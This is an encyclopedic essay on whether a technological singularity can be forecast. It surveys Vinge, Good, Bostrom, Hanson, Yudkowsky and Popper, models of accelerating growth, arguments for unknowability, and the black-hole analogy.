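# Can a technological singularity be forecast?

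## What a singularity is and what it would mean to forecast one

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or its makers so intelligent, that earlier patterns of history stop applying. Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value goes to infinity, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers disagree about whether anyone can forecast a technological singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045, according to the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that people will have to discard their old models at that point, and he called what lies beyond it unknowable. Others think that people can predict the broad outcome but not the details, and some doubt that any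 observation could settle the question.

The idea is older than Vinge's essay. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines or give a date.

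The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and this would start a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

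Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge quotes in his own essay. Nobody did, so Good was wrong about the timing. But his argument about machines designing machines doesn't depend on a date, so the failed forecast alone does not refute it.

### One word, several claims

By 1998 the word had come to cover so much that the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to pin it down. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and thirteen did. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that sometimes one author meant different things on different occasions. He separated three claims:

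- Verticality: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: somebody creates artificial intelligence beyond the human level.
- Unpredictability: there is a point past which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Any of these could be true without the others. Bostrom thought that a mature nanotechnology that could build almost anything molecule by molecule would make progress very fast by present standards, even if nobody had built a superintelligence. He also asked what people would say if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability failed: that the singularity hadn't happened, or that it had happened but was different from what Vinge thought. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one that people needed to settle to avoid misunderstanding one another. Tim Tyler's *The Singularity is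 Nonsense* quotes Bostrom's list and goes further, arguing that everyone should drop the word "singularity" and go back to Good's "intelligence explosion".

The novelist and critic Damien Broderick, another of Hanson's commentators, passed on a different list of three versions of the singularity from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future. In the Transcension, people change themselves into something more than human and beyond present understanding, for instance by copying their minds into computers. The Inflexion Point is the moment on an S-shaped curve when growth is fastest and begins to slow. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which we cannot predict or understand much because things have become too strange. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because people tend to end the discussion by saying that nobody can predict anything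 about such a world.

The Inflexion Point fits badly with the other meanings of "singularity". Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, on Sandberg's website, lists it beside the more usual meaning, a time when change is too fast for anyone today to imagine the result. On an S-shaped curve, change is fastest at the inflexion point and then slows, so a person living after it would see the world change less each year and might find it easier to forecast. Someone who uses the word in this sense and someone who means Verticality can agree on all the data so far and still expect opposite things afterwards.

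Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings in the literature. Most fall into three groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in a finite time, which he found few people, if any, think plausible. He noted that some critics nonetheless assume everyone means this and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

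Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had used much the same grouping in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one. He named one school after the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, because no signal from inside it can reach a distant observer.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
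|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which we can tell with fair precision when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
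| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence is the source of technology. If technology improves intelligence, the loop closes and feeds back. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and minds far beyond the human soon follow. |

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. If technology speeds up, the tools for improving intelligence arrive sooner. If those tools work, technology speeds up again, and a world with smarter minds in it is likely to be strange.

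The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind, which the Event Horizon school holds to be impossible. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after the work moves from human neurons to much faster hardware, while the Intelligence Explosion school expects the pace to jump. These two schools also contradict each other, because the Intelligence Explosion school predicts that intelligence will rise steeply and reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits, and the Event Horizon school holds that this period is unpredictable.

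So an argument for one school does not support "the singularity" in general, and refuting one school may not refute the others. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law will continue or that technological trends are exponential. Evidence that chips have stopped improving on schedule would therefore weaken Kurzweil's case much more than theirs.

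### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The debate involves two kinds of growth that popular accounts often confuse. One is exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. If money at a fixed interest rate takes ten years to double, it takes ten more to double again, however large the sum has become. The sum eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly as the quantity rises that the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. In the simplest case, each doubling of the quantity halves the next doubling time. The table compares exponential and hyperbolic growth, both starting from a quantity of 1 in year 0 with a first doubling time of ten years.

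| Quantity grows | Exponential: years taken | Exponential: year reached | Hyperbolic: years taken | Hyperbolic: year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| from 2 to 4 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| from 4 to 8 | 10 | 30 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| from 8 to 16 | 10 | 40 | 1.25 | 18.75 |
| from 16 to 32 | 10 | 50 | 0.625 | 19.375 |

The two columns match at year 0 and year 10, then diverge. The hyperbolic doubling times (10 years, 5, 2.5 and so on) add up to a total that approaches 20 years but never exceeds it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. The tenth ends about a week before that date, while the exponential quantity takes a century to double ten times. Year 20 is the formula's finite-time singularity, the date at which it gives an infinite value. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something else must happen on or before that date, and the formula contains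 no information about what.

A doubling time can keep shrinking without producing such a date. Suppose successive doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 3⅓, then 2½, with the nth doubling taking 10/n years. Growth is then faster than exponential, but the sum of these times has no limit, so the quantity stays finite in every year. Kurzweil's model of the growth of world knowledge is roughly of this type, as Sandberg presents it in a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). Because the curve in such a model is finite at every date, a forecast such as 2045 has to come from some threshold on it.

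Tyler makes a similar complaint about plain exponential growth. An exponential curve has the same shape at every point, so no point on it is singular. The "knee" where it appears to turn upward depends on how the axes are scaled.

Sandberg's chapter describes work in which Hanson fitted estimates of world economic output over the past two million years with three successive exponential modes, which seem to match hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Within each era the growth rate was roughly constant, so no era's curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Over the whole period, however, growth speeds up much as a hyperbola does. A forecaster who fits one smooth curve to all the data therefore gets a date for a singularity, while one who uses Hanson's three modes still has to ask whether a fourth is coming.

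### Three questions in one

Forecasting a singularity involves at least three questions: when it will arrive, how fast it will unfold, and what the world will be like afterwards. The strong claims that Yudkowsky attributes to three schools of thought each address one of these questions. The Accelerating Change school says when it will arrive, the Intelligence Explosion school says how fast it will unfold, and the Event Horizon school denies that the third question can be answered.

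It is possible to answer one of these questions and not another. An engineer may be able to say which villages will flood if a dam fails, and roughly how long the water will take to reach them, but have no idea what year it will fail. Conversely, we know the date of the next scheduled election without knowing for certain who will win it.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff produced a model of how quickly a singularity would follow once machines reached human-level ability. He supposed that machines would one day roughly match human computer scientists and join them in their work. The larger this combined community, the faster computing gets cheaper, and cheaper computing allows more machine researchers to be added. According to Sandberg's chapter in More and Vita-More, the model reaches infinity less than five years after machines reach the human level. With a tenth of the spending it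 takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one. The model doesn't predict when machines will reach the human level, so it is consistent with that happening in ten years or in two hundred.

People who agree that human-level AI is coming can also disagree about how fast change will follow. Max More, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's discussion, had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he expected what he called a "Surge". He argued that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, and that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Vinge thought a "hard takeoff" likely, meaning a very sudden jump from human-level to far greater intelligence. Sandberg points out that a "fast" singularity could mean fast on the timescale of computers, hardware development,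 human life or history.

In his own contribution to that discussion, in September 1998, Vinge ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he remarked that betting on them was foolish. He ranked a very hard takeoff spread across many small networked devices first. Second was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complexity in software. Vinge is the person best known for calling the aftermath unknowable, and his ranking is consistent with that view, at least on this point, because it forecasts whether the change comes and how abruptly, which is a separate question from what the world would be like afterward.

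How much someone can claim to know about the world after a singularity depends on how detailed a description they are asked for. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* argues that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we cannot now conceive, though we cannot say which ideas. Similarly, someone can be unsure what will happen and still be fairly sure that it will be large. A person who fails to name the institutions of that world might still correctly forecast whether it contains any humans.

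### What counts as a forecast

A forecast does not have to be certain, or even close to it. Michael Nielsen, a quantum-computing researcher who also wrote for Hanson's discussion, gave the example of the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability. For Nielsen, predicting means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others, so ruling out even a few is a start.

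A forecast of the arrival date is therefore a set of probabilities spread over future years, with some probability left for "never". A hypothetical forecaster might put 10% on the next five years, 50% on the thirty after that, and 40% on later or never. Quoting only the median year leaves out most of this information. A single outcome will rarely show the spread to be wrong, so such forecasts are hard to test.

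Forecasts are judged against an uninformed guess, which gives every outcome on a list the same probability. In an election with two candidates, each gets one half, and a forecaster who does better than that over many elections has some relevant knowledge. For the world after superintelligence, there is no agreed list of outcomes, and the guess changes with the list. "Humans survive" gets one half if the only alternative is that they do not, and one tenth if it is one of ten scenarios. Anyone who claims that forecasts about that world are no better than guessing therefore has to say which list of outcomes the guess uses.

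A prediction horizon is the distance into the future beyond which forecasts do no better than such a guess. Tyler observes that some things become unpredictable within seconds while others remain highly predictable over billions of years, because small uncertainties grow at different rates in different systems. He concludes that prediction does not break down at any particular point in the future. For Vinge's wall to exist, a great many separate horizons must fall at about the same point, and Vinge thinks they do because of the arrival of smarter minds.

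Unpredictability in Vinge's sense also requires a stronger kind of ignorance than forecasters usually admit to. A forecasting horizon can move outward when somebody collects better data or finds a better theory, as has happened with the weather. Bostrom noted in a 1998 comment that Vinge's Unpredictability rules this out. It claims that knowledge of the world after smarter-than-human minds is impossible now, not merely scarce. If that were right, Bostrom pointed out, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could anticipate how any present action would affect the world after it.

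## The case that the future past smarter-than-human minds cannot be known

The claim that nobody can know what follows smarter-than-human minds has an absolute version and a weaker one. The absolute version, the unknowability claim, is that such knowledge is impossible now. Bostrom called this Unpredictability. The weaker version is that the world after such minds is harder to foresee or understand than the results of earlier changes were, but people can still learn something about it.

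Writers have argued for one or another of these conclusions in three ways. Vinge started from the gap in intelligence between people and the minds that would overtake them. The philosopher Karl Popper started from the growth of knowledge, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book criticizing Marxism and similar doctrines. Others, including Damien Broderick, started from the speed of change. The arguments rest on different premises, so one can fail without undermining the others.

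### Vinge's argument from the gap in intelligence

Vinge ran into the problem as a writer of fiction. He told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, 1966), was about amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but Vinge never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

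The wiki entry *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's account of this letter. He concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He also suggested waiting until the superman is senile, an option Campbell had not mentioned. Vinge had begun with a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found that it led to something he couldn't describe.

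Yudkowsky later turned the moral into a rule, which he named after Vinge, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew what such a character would think would have to be that smart too. Authors can cheat in limited ways, such as planting a useful object three chapters early, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or declaring that a clever-sounding plan works. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These tricks imitate a faster mind fairly well, but they are much worse at imitating a better one.

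In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more than that. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. His argument for unknowability depends on strong superhumanity, because a person with enough time could in principle retrace the thoughts of a merely faster person, but extra time would not let the dog retrace a human thought.

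Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached it soon, and even stories about empires spanning a few planets seemed to belong beyond the wall. In 1983 he had already compared the change to a black hole. Vinge (1993) described it in *Technological Singularity*, the version of the essay printed in *Whole Earth Review*, as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he had only analogies for what happens a month or a day afterwards, and the one he gave was the rise of humankind among the animals.

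In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview about his fiction, Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, people could explain the world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. He argued that people could understand the unexpected consequences of earlier inventions once they happened, but he expected the consequences of superhuman intelligence to be "fundamentally unintelligible".

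This goes further than saying that the future is hard to predict. Twain did not need to foresee our world in order to understand it when somebody showed him round. Vinge is claiming that people like us would fail even with a guide. His argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will produce minds that stand to human minds about as human minds stand to a goldfish's.
2. Those minds will shape the world that follows.
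3. A goldfish cannot understand the human world, however well somebody explains it.
4. So people with today's minds could not understand the world that follows, however well somebody explained it.
5. Nobody can forecast what they could not understand even if somebody told them.
6. So nobody can now know what that world will be like.

This is the only argument that establishes the absolute claim if all its premises are true. But premises 1 and 5 are open to doubt.

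Premise 1 is an analogy, and Hanson questioned it in his 1998 discussion. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and they have a general language that can express a very wide range of claims. A much more capable mind might use concepts that nobody has developed yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think those concepts could not be explained to us. On his view, people have already crossed the threshold for understanding other minds. Vinge's argument requires another threshold above the human level, but the rise of humankind is evidence only of one below it.

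Premise 5 treats understanding and forecasting as the same thing. A dog can learn that its owner comes home at six without knowing what a job is. Vinge's essay also contains guesses about the world after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and he thought human extinction was possible. He even wrote that our best guesses about that world would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, but if nothing about it could be known, no guess would be better than any other.

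The roboticist Hans Moravec raised a different objection at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence, as Vinge recalled in a 2008 conversation (Orban 2024, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*). Moravec accepted everything Vinge expected but objected to the word "singularity". He argued that someone whose intelligence rose along with the technology would see a smooth transition, and said that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge granted that the future's unintelligibility may be moot if people become smarter as they go.

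Moravec's objection matters less for forecasting than it seems to, though. It gives a reason to think some people will understand the new world when they live in it, but a forecaster has to describe that world now, with a present-day mind. Vinge already allowed for this when he defined the singularity in the Blaschke interview, calling the world afterwards unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity".

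### The chess version

Yudkowsky (2007) stated a tighter form of the argument when he described the Event Horizon school, to which he does not belong. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move, you would have to play chess at its level. Yudkowsky presented this as the school's reasoning for its strong claim that the future past superhuman minds is "absolutely unpredictable".

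A LessWrong contributor, steven0461, in *Event Horizon Thesis*, put the reasoning as a proof by contradiction: if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. For chess the steps are:

1. Suppose that a person who plays worse than Deep Blue can always predict its exact move.
2. That person could make the predicted move in their own games.
3. They would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
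4. This contradicts the assumption that they play worse.
5. So a person who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always predict its exact move.

The argument applies to any difference in skill, even between two club players, so it doesn't depend on the goldfish comparison or on a threshold above the human level. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that the person must predict without a machine's help, since somebody with a copy of Deep Blue could run it and read off the move. This exception is of little use for forecasting a superintelligence, because nobody today has one to run.

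The proof shows only that a forecaster cannot predict every move exactly, which is a much narrower conclusion than "absolutely unpredictable". A forecaster can fall far short of exact prediction and still know something. Suppose a position offers thirty legal moves, so an uninformed guess is right one time in thirty. A decent amateur who names the computer's move one time in three does ten times better than chance, but would still lose nearly every game. The proof also concerns moves, not results, and Arbital points out that people can become more confident that a program will win as they become less sure of its next move.

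The chess version is the more secure half of Vinge's case, but it supports only the weaker claim, that we cannot predict everything a smarter-than-human mind does. The claim that we can predict nothing about the world such a mind makes still depends on the goldfish comparison.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper was arguing against what he called historicism, which Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* describes as the view that scientific laws allow us to predict the future of human history. The main example was Marxism, in which economic laws were supposed to show that capitalism would go through worsening crises until socialism replaced it.

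Popper had most of his case against this by 1935, according to the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but he came to think it showed only that historicism was a poor method that bears no fruit. In the preface to the 1957 book he announced something stronger. He now had a refutation, and it rested on "strictly logical reasons". The core of it is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
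2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore collapses.

Most people will accept step 1, and Popper thought that even those who see ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. The argument depends mainly on step 2. Suppose that physicists will first discover some theory in 2050. If you could predict it today, in full and with good reasons, you would already have the theory, and it would not be a discovery of 2050. Popper used "knowledge" to mean roughly what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines, so his argument does not require certainty. He also argued more generally that no scientific predictor, whether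 a human scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Popper's argument covers calculating machines as well as people, which makes it very different from Vinge's. Vinge argues that we can't know this future because we are less intelligent than whoever will be making history. Popper's obstacle would exist even if nobody ever got smarter, and a superintelligence would face it too, since it could not write down its own discoveries before making them. The obstacle also applies to every period, so people in 1750 couldn't have known the science of 1850.

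Popper's argument is therefore an awkward one for a singularity. If it shows that the future is unknowable, it shows this about next century whether or not anyone builds a smarter mind, so it gives no special point after which prediction fails. It gives such a point only if we add that history will depend much more on new knowledge after smarter minds arrive than it does now. That premise comes from Good rather than Popper, and it is plausible if Good was right about machines designing better machines, because each new design would itself be new knowledge.

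The standard reply to Popper is that one need not know the solution to a problem to predict that people will solve it. Mises Wire gives the example of television, which some people predicted at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set. They could do this because they could describe what the invention would do. They did not need to know how to build one to think about a world in which people watch distant events at home.

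Vinge also uses the example of television when he tells the story of Campbell's letter. He says that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could predict it, but that such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. He seems to accept the standard reply for ordinary inventions, but to think it fails once the inventors are much smarter than the forecaster.

Even without smarter inventors, the reply covers only problems that somebody can already state. In 1900 a person could have predicted that doctors would one day cure some particular infection, but nobody could have predicted that physicists would learn to correct errors in a quantum computer, because nobody had the concepts to describe the problem. The reply can therefore help with a question we already know to ask, such as whether people will still die of cancer. But if the important facts about a later world are answers to questions that no one has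 yet thought of, the television example doesn't help a forecaster predict them.

The Mises Wire article rejects Popper's argument more directly. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now. By that definition nobody has any of it now, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be. The article compares the argument to a professor telling students before an exam that they won't know some of the answers, because it's impossible to know the answers to questions you don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions.

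This objection seems right but makes little difference in practice. Popper can no longer claim to have proved by logic alone that future discoveries cannot be anticipated. But the article concedes that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated, and that the future probably will be too. That is good evidence from experience for the same conclusion.

"The future course of history" is also ambiguous. If it means all the important developments, Popper's conclusion is very likely true. If it means any important development, the conclusion doesn't follow. Mises Wire notes that Popper could be right that nobody can know the whole course of history and a Marxist could still be right that capitalism is doomed, since that might be one of the things we do know. In the preface, Popper himself allowed some social predictions, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under stated conditions,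 and he limited his result to historical developments so far as the growth of knowledge influences them. By his own account, then, his argument supports only the weaker claim. It gives us reason to expect large gaps in any forecast of a world full of new science, but it doesn't settle whether the rest of the forecast is accurate.

### The argument from speed

Broderick's version of the singularity depends on change being fast, unlike Vinge's and Popper's arguments. He called it "the Spike", because a graph of technological progress against time would look like one, and published a book under that title in 1997. In his contribution to Hanson's discussion, he described what Vinge meant as "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies". He thought the curve would at some point become so steep that technology would advance faster than people could foresee.

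Vinge recalled in his 1993 essay that when he began writing, he could easily come up with ideas that took decades to spread into the general culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed to him more like eighteen months. He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older, though he saw the same effect in others. This is one writer's impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates the argument that people have less and less time to get ahead of events.

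The steps are something like these:

1. Making a forecast takes time, because somebody has to observe the world, build a model of it and tell people the result.
2. As change speeds up, the world outgrows any given model sooner.
3. There is a limit to how much people can speed up their observing and modelling.
4. So if change keeps speeding up, the world will eventually outgrow each model before anyone can use it.
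5. From then on, every forecast is stale when it arrives.

Suppose a forecaster needs six months to collect data and publish. If the quantity they are studying doubles every ten years, it grows by about 3.5% in that time, and hardly anyone will notice. If it doubles every six months, it is twice as large by publication. If it doubles every month, it is 64 times as large, and the published figure is useless as a description of the present.

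But a forecaster who knows about the monthly doubling can allow for the delay by multiplying by 64. Fast change makes a forecast stale only if the pattern of change also shifts in ways the forecaster missed. Step 2 therefore needs a source of surprises as well as speed. The surprises could come from new discoveries, as in Popper's argument, or from smarter minds, as in Vinge's, so the argument from speed depends on one of these other arguments. Without one, it proves only that forecasters have to update more often.

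Step 3 is also doubtful, because forecasters can use the same technology as everybody else. Alexander Chislenko, who also wrote for Hanson's discussion, expected many areas to keep growing faster than unaided people could analyse. But he thought large research organisations might have increasingly accurate models of the whole system and predict its behaviour better than any of their predecessors had.

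Chislenko also asked when we could say that the system's behaviour is unpredictable, and answered that for most people this point "has already arrived". Most people have never tried to understand the trends that drive technological society, and those who have tried have caught only glimpses. He thought a future with more and smarter people and machines would look about as confusing to them as the present does, and would just change faster. He wanted to replace "Singularity" with "Concept Horizon", partly because a horizon depends on the observer.

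If Chislenko is right, the argument from speed puts the limit of foresight at different points for different people. An engineer who designs chips loses track of the technology later than somebody who only buys the products, and a well-equipped institute may lose track later still. In a 1999 essay for the Long Now Foundation, Stewart Brand imagined society splitting along these lines, so that only people near the leading edge of technology could make sense of the world. He also noticed that people had begun to treat what may happen decades from now as "not just unknown, but unknowable". That attitude, however widespread, isn't evidence that the future is unknowable, and Brand worried about it because it makes haste look like a virtue.

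The argument is most convincing when the change is extremely abrupt. Vinge told Orban that he could imagine the whole transition taking about a hundred hours, which he found very scary and most of his friends thought terribly unlikely. As partial support, he mentioned Slammer, a computer worm that, as he remembered the studies, reached nearly all its accessible targets worldwide within about twenty minutes. Nobody could have observed the worm, modelled it and issued a useful warning in that time.

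Yet specialists were able to work out afterwards what Slammer had done. Its speed stopped people from forecasting it in time but not from understanding it later, whereas the goldfish could not understand it even with the studies in front of it. The argument from speed therefore supports at most the weaker claim that, as change accelerates, the prediction horizon may come closer in years, and by different amounts for different observers.

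Vinge based his argument on superhuman intelligence rather than speed. In 1993 he called such intelligence the essence of the singularity and wrote that without it we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. In 2008 he added that even von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand probably won't come about unless someone makes or becomes something smarter than a human.

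### Vinge's restatement of 1998

Vinge stated the absolute version of his view most plainly in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995) for *Wired*. He said the arrival of smarter machines is called a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Hanson asked Vinge to take this claim back. He noted that Vinge admitted to liking to think about what things would be like afterwards, and concluded that Vinge did not really believe in the opaque wall. He also thought the word "unknowable" was harmful because it had become a mental block for many smart people who might otherwise have thought seriously about what comes next. He said some of Vinge's fans even rebuked others for trying.

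In his answer, *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) said that early in the discussion he had reduced his point to two statements. The first was that superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

He then said that this leaves the form of the post-human world completely open. He enjoyed speculation about it, including his own, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business speculating. The scenarios often conflicted, and he considered some more likely than others.

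This is a much weaker position than the one in *Wired*. Something can be "less understandable" while people still understand quite a lot about it. Considering one scenario for the post-human world likelier than another is also forecasting, in Nielsen's sense of giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. If that world were completely unknowable, Vinge would have had no grounds for thinking one of his scenarios likelier than another.

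Vinge's reply contains an example of partial knowledge. He thought that uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, would in its most conservative form give only weak superhumanity, as people ran the copies faster and faster. The copies would be superhuman in a way to the outside world, but they would not become much greater in themselves, and even the consequences of immortality would stay within the limits of the original design. So how much we can know about the world afterwards seems to depend on which kind of mind comes first, and for Vinge the copied human is one of the easier cases to predict.

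In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) replied that he had been mistaken to think Vinge had a concept specific enough to hold a focused discussion together. By "singularity", he wrote, Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but was not willing to elaborate on them or defend them.

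Hanson's criticism is a little unfair to Vinge, who said that progress would become harder to understand, and not every big change has that effect. But Hanson is right that the statement commits no one to much. Vinge made his claim easier to believe in 1998 partly by making it vaguer. "Qualitatively less understandable" doesn't specify which things we would fail to understand, or how badly, so a critic has nothing definite to argue against.

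He did not stick to it, either. In the 2003 interview with Blaschke he again called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable", and said his opinions had not changed substantially since 1981. Later in the interview he said only that what things are like afterwards is "probably" unknown from our perspective. He seems to have moved between the two versions without distinguishing them, which would explain why his readers couldn't agree on what he believed. In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of "not being able to see beyond" than most people, and gave the goldfish as his reason.

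## The comparison with a black hole

When Vinge named the technological singularity, he compared the arrival of smarter-than-human minds to a black hole. Writers have since repeated the comparison to explain why nobody can predict what comes after. The comparison could refer to either of two features of a black hole. The singularity is at the centre, where physicists' theory of gravity breaks down. The event horizon surrounds it, and there the theory works well but signals from inside cannot get out. Writers often name one feature and describe the other, although the two have different implications for forecasting.

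### Singularities and horizons in physics

Physicists describe black holes with general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, explained what happens when the core of a star is too massive for any pressure to hold it up. The core keeps shrinking, and its density and the curvature of space and time grow without limit within a finite time, as measured by somebody falling with it. Every path that leads to this point, called the singularity, ends there because the equations give no way to continue it. Most physicists take the infinite values as a sign that general relativity is incomplete, and they expect a quantum theory of gravity to improve on it.

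The event horizon is farther out. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, it is a sphere whose size is called the Schwarzschild radius:

r = 2GM/c²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the black hole and c is the speed of light. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.47 km, so the Schwarzschild radius is about 3 km. The Sun's actual radius is about 700,000 km, so it has no horizon. It would have one only if all its mass were squeezed into a ball about 6 km across.

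Nothing in the geometry itself becomes infinite at a black hole's horizon. The usual formula for that geometry contains a term that does, but only because of the coordinates, much as lines of longitude meet at the North Pole although the ground there is ordinary. The problem disappears in the coordinates that Martin Kruskal published in 1960.

The matter doesn't have to be very dense when it crosses the horizon, either. Ruffini and Wheeler give the example of a huge, thin cloud of dust that is still dust after shrinking to a hundred-thousandth of its original radius. From their figures, the cloud has the mass of about a billion Suns and is by then well inside its Schwarzschild radius, yet it is only about a tenth as dense as water.

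Someone far from a black hole sees a falling object approach the horizon ever more slowly and never sees it cross. Someone falling with the object crosses in a finite time and goes on to the centre. Once inside, they can't turn back or even stay where they are, because distance from the centre now behaves like time. The singularity is then a moment in their future rather than a place they could steer around. In a black hole of a billion solar masses, they would reach it in a little over four hours at most.

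### Which part writers have meant

*When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) traces the term's modern use to Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. There Vinge compared the coming transition to the singularity itself, the knotted space-time at a black hole's centre, and called it just as impenetrable. A horizon hides this centre from outside, and Vinge's later descriptions draw on both parts. His "opaque wall across the future" sounds like a horizon, while his remark that we must discard our old models fits a singularity, where a theory stops working.

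Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Vinge for *Wired* in 1995, conflated the singularity with the event horizon in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog The Technium. He described an object falling into a black hole and passing a point beyond which no information about it can escape. He called this a singularity, but the point he described is the event horizon.

On the first page of the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the coming Singularity is already transforming every human institution, much as a black hole alters the patterns of matter and energy speeding toward its event horizon. He was describing the effects of approaching the horizon and had not yet addressed whether anyone can see past it.

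Later in the chapter Kurzweil traced the word "singularity" from mathematics into astrophysics, and noted that a black hole's event horizon is finite in size and that the forces are infinite only at the centre. The distinction suits his theory, because the growth rates he expects are finite at every date. He thought they would become so extreme that they would appear to "rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who had not enhanced their minds. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near* he defended his use of the word by pointing out that it is hard to see beyond the Singularity, just as it is hard to see beyond an event horizon.

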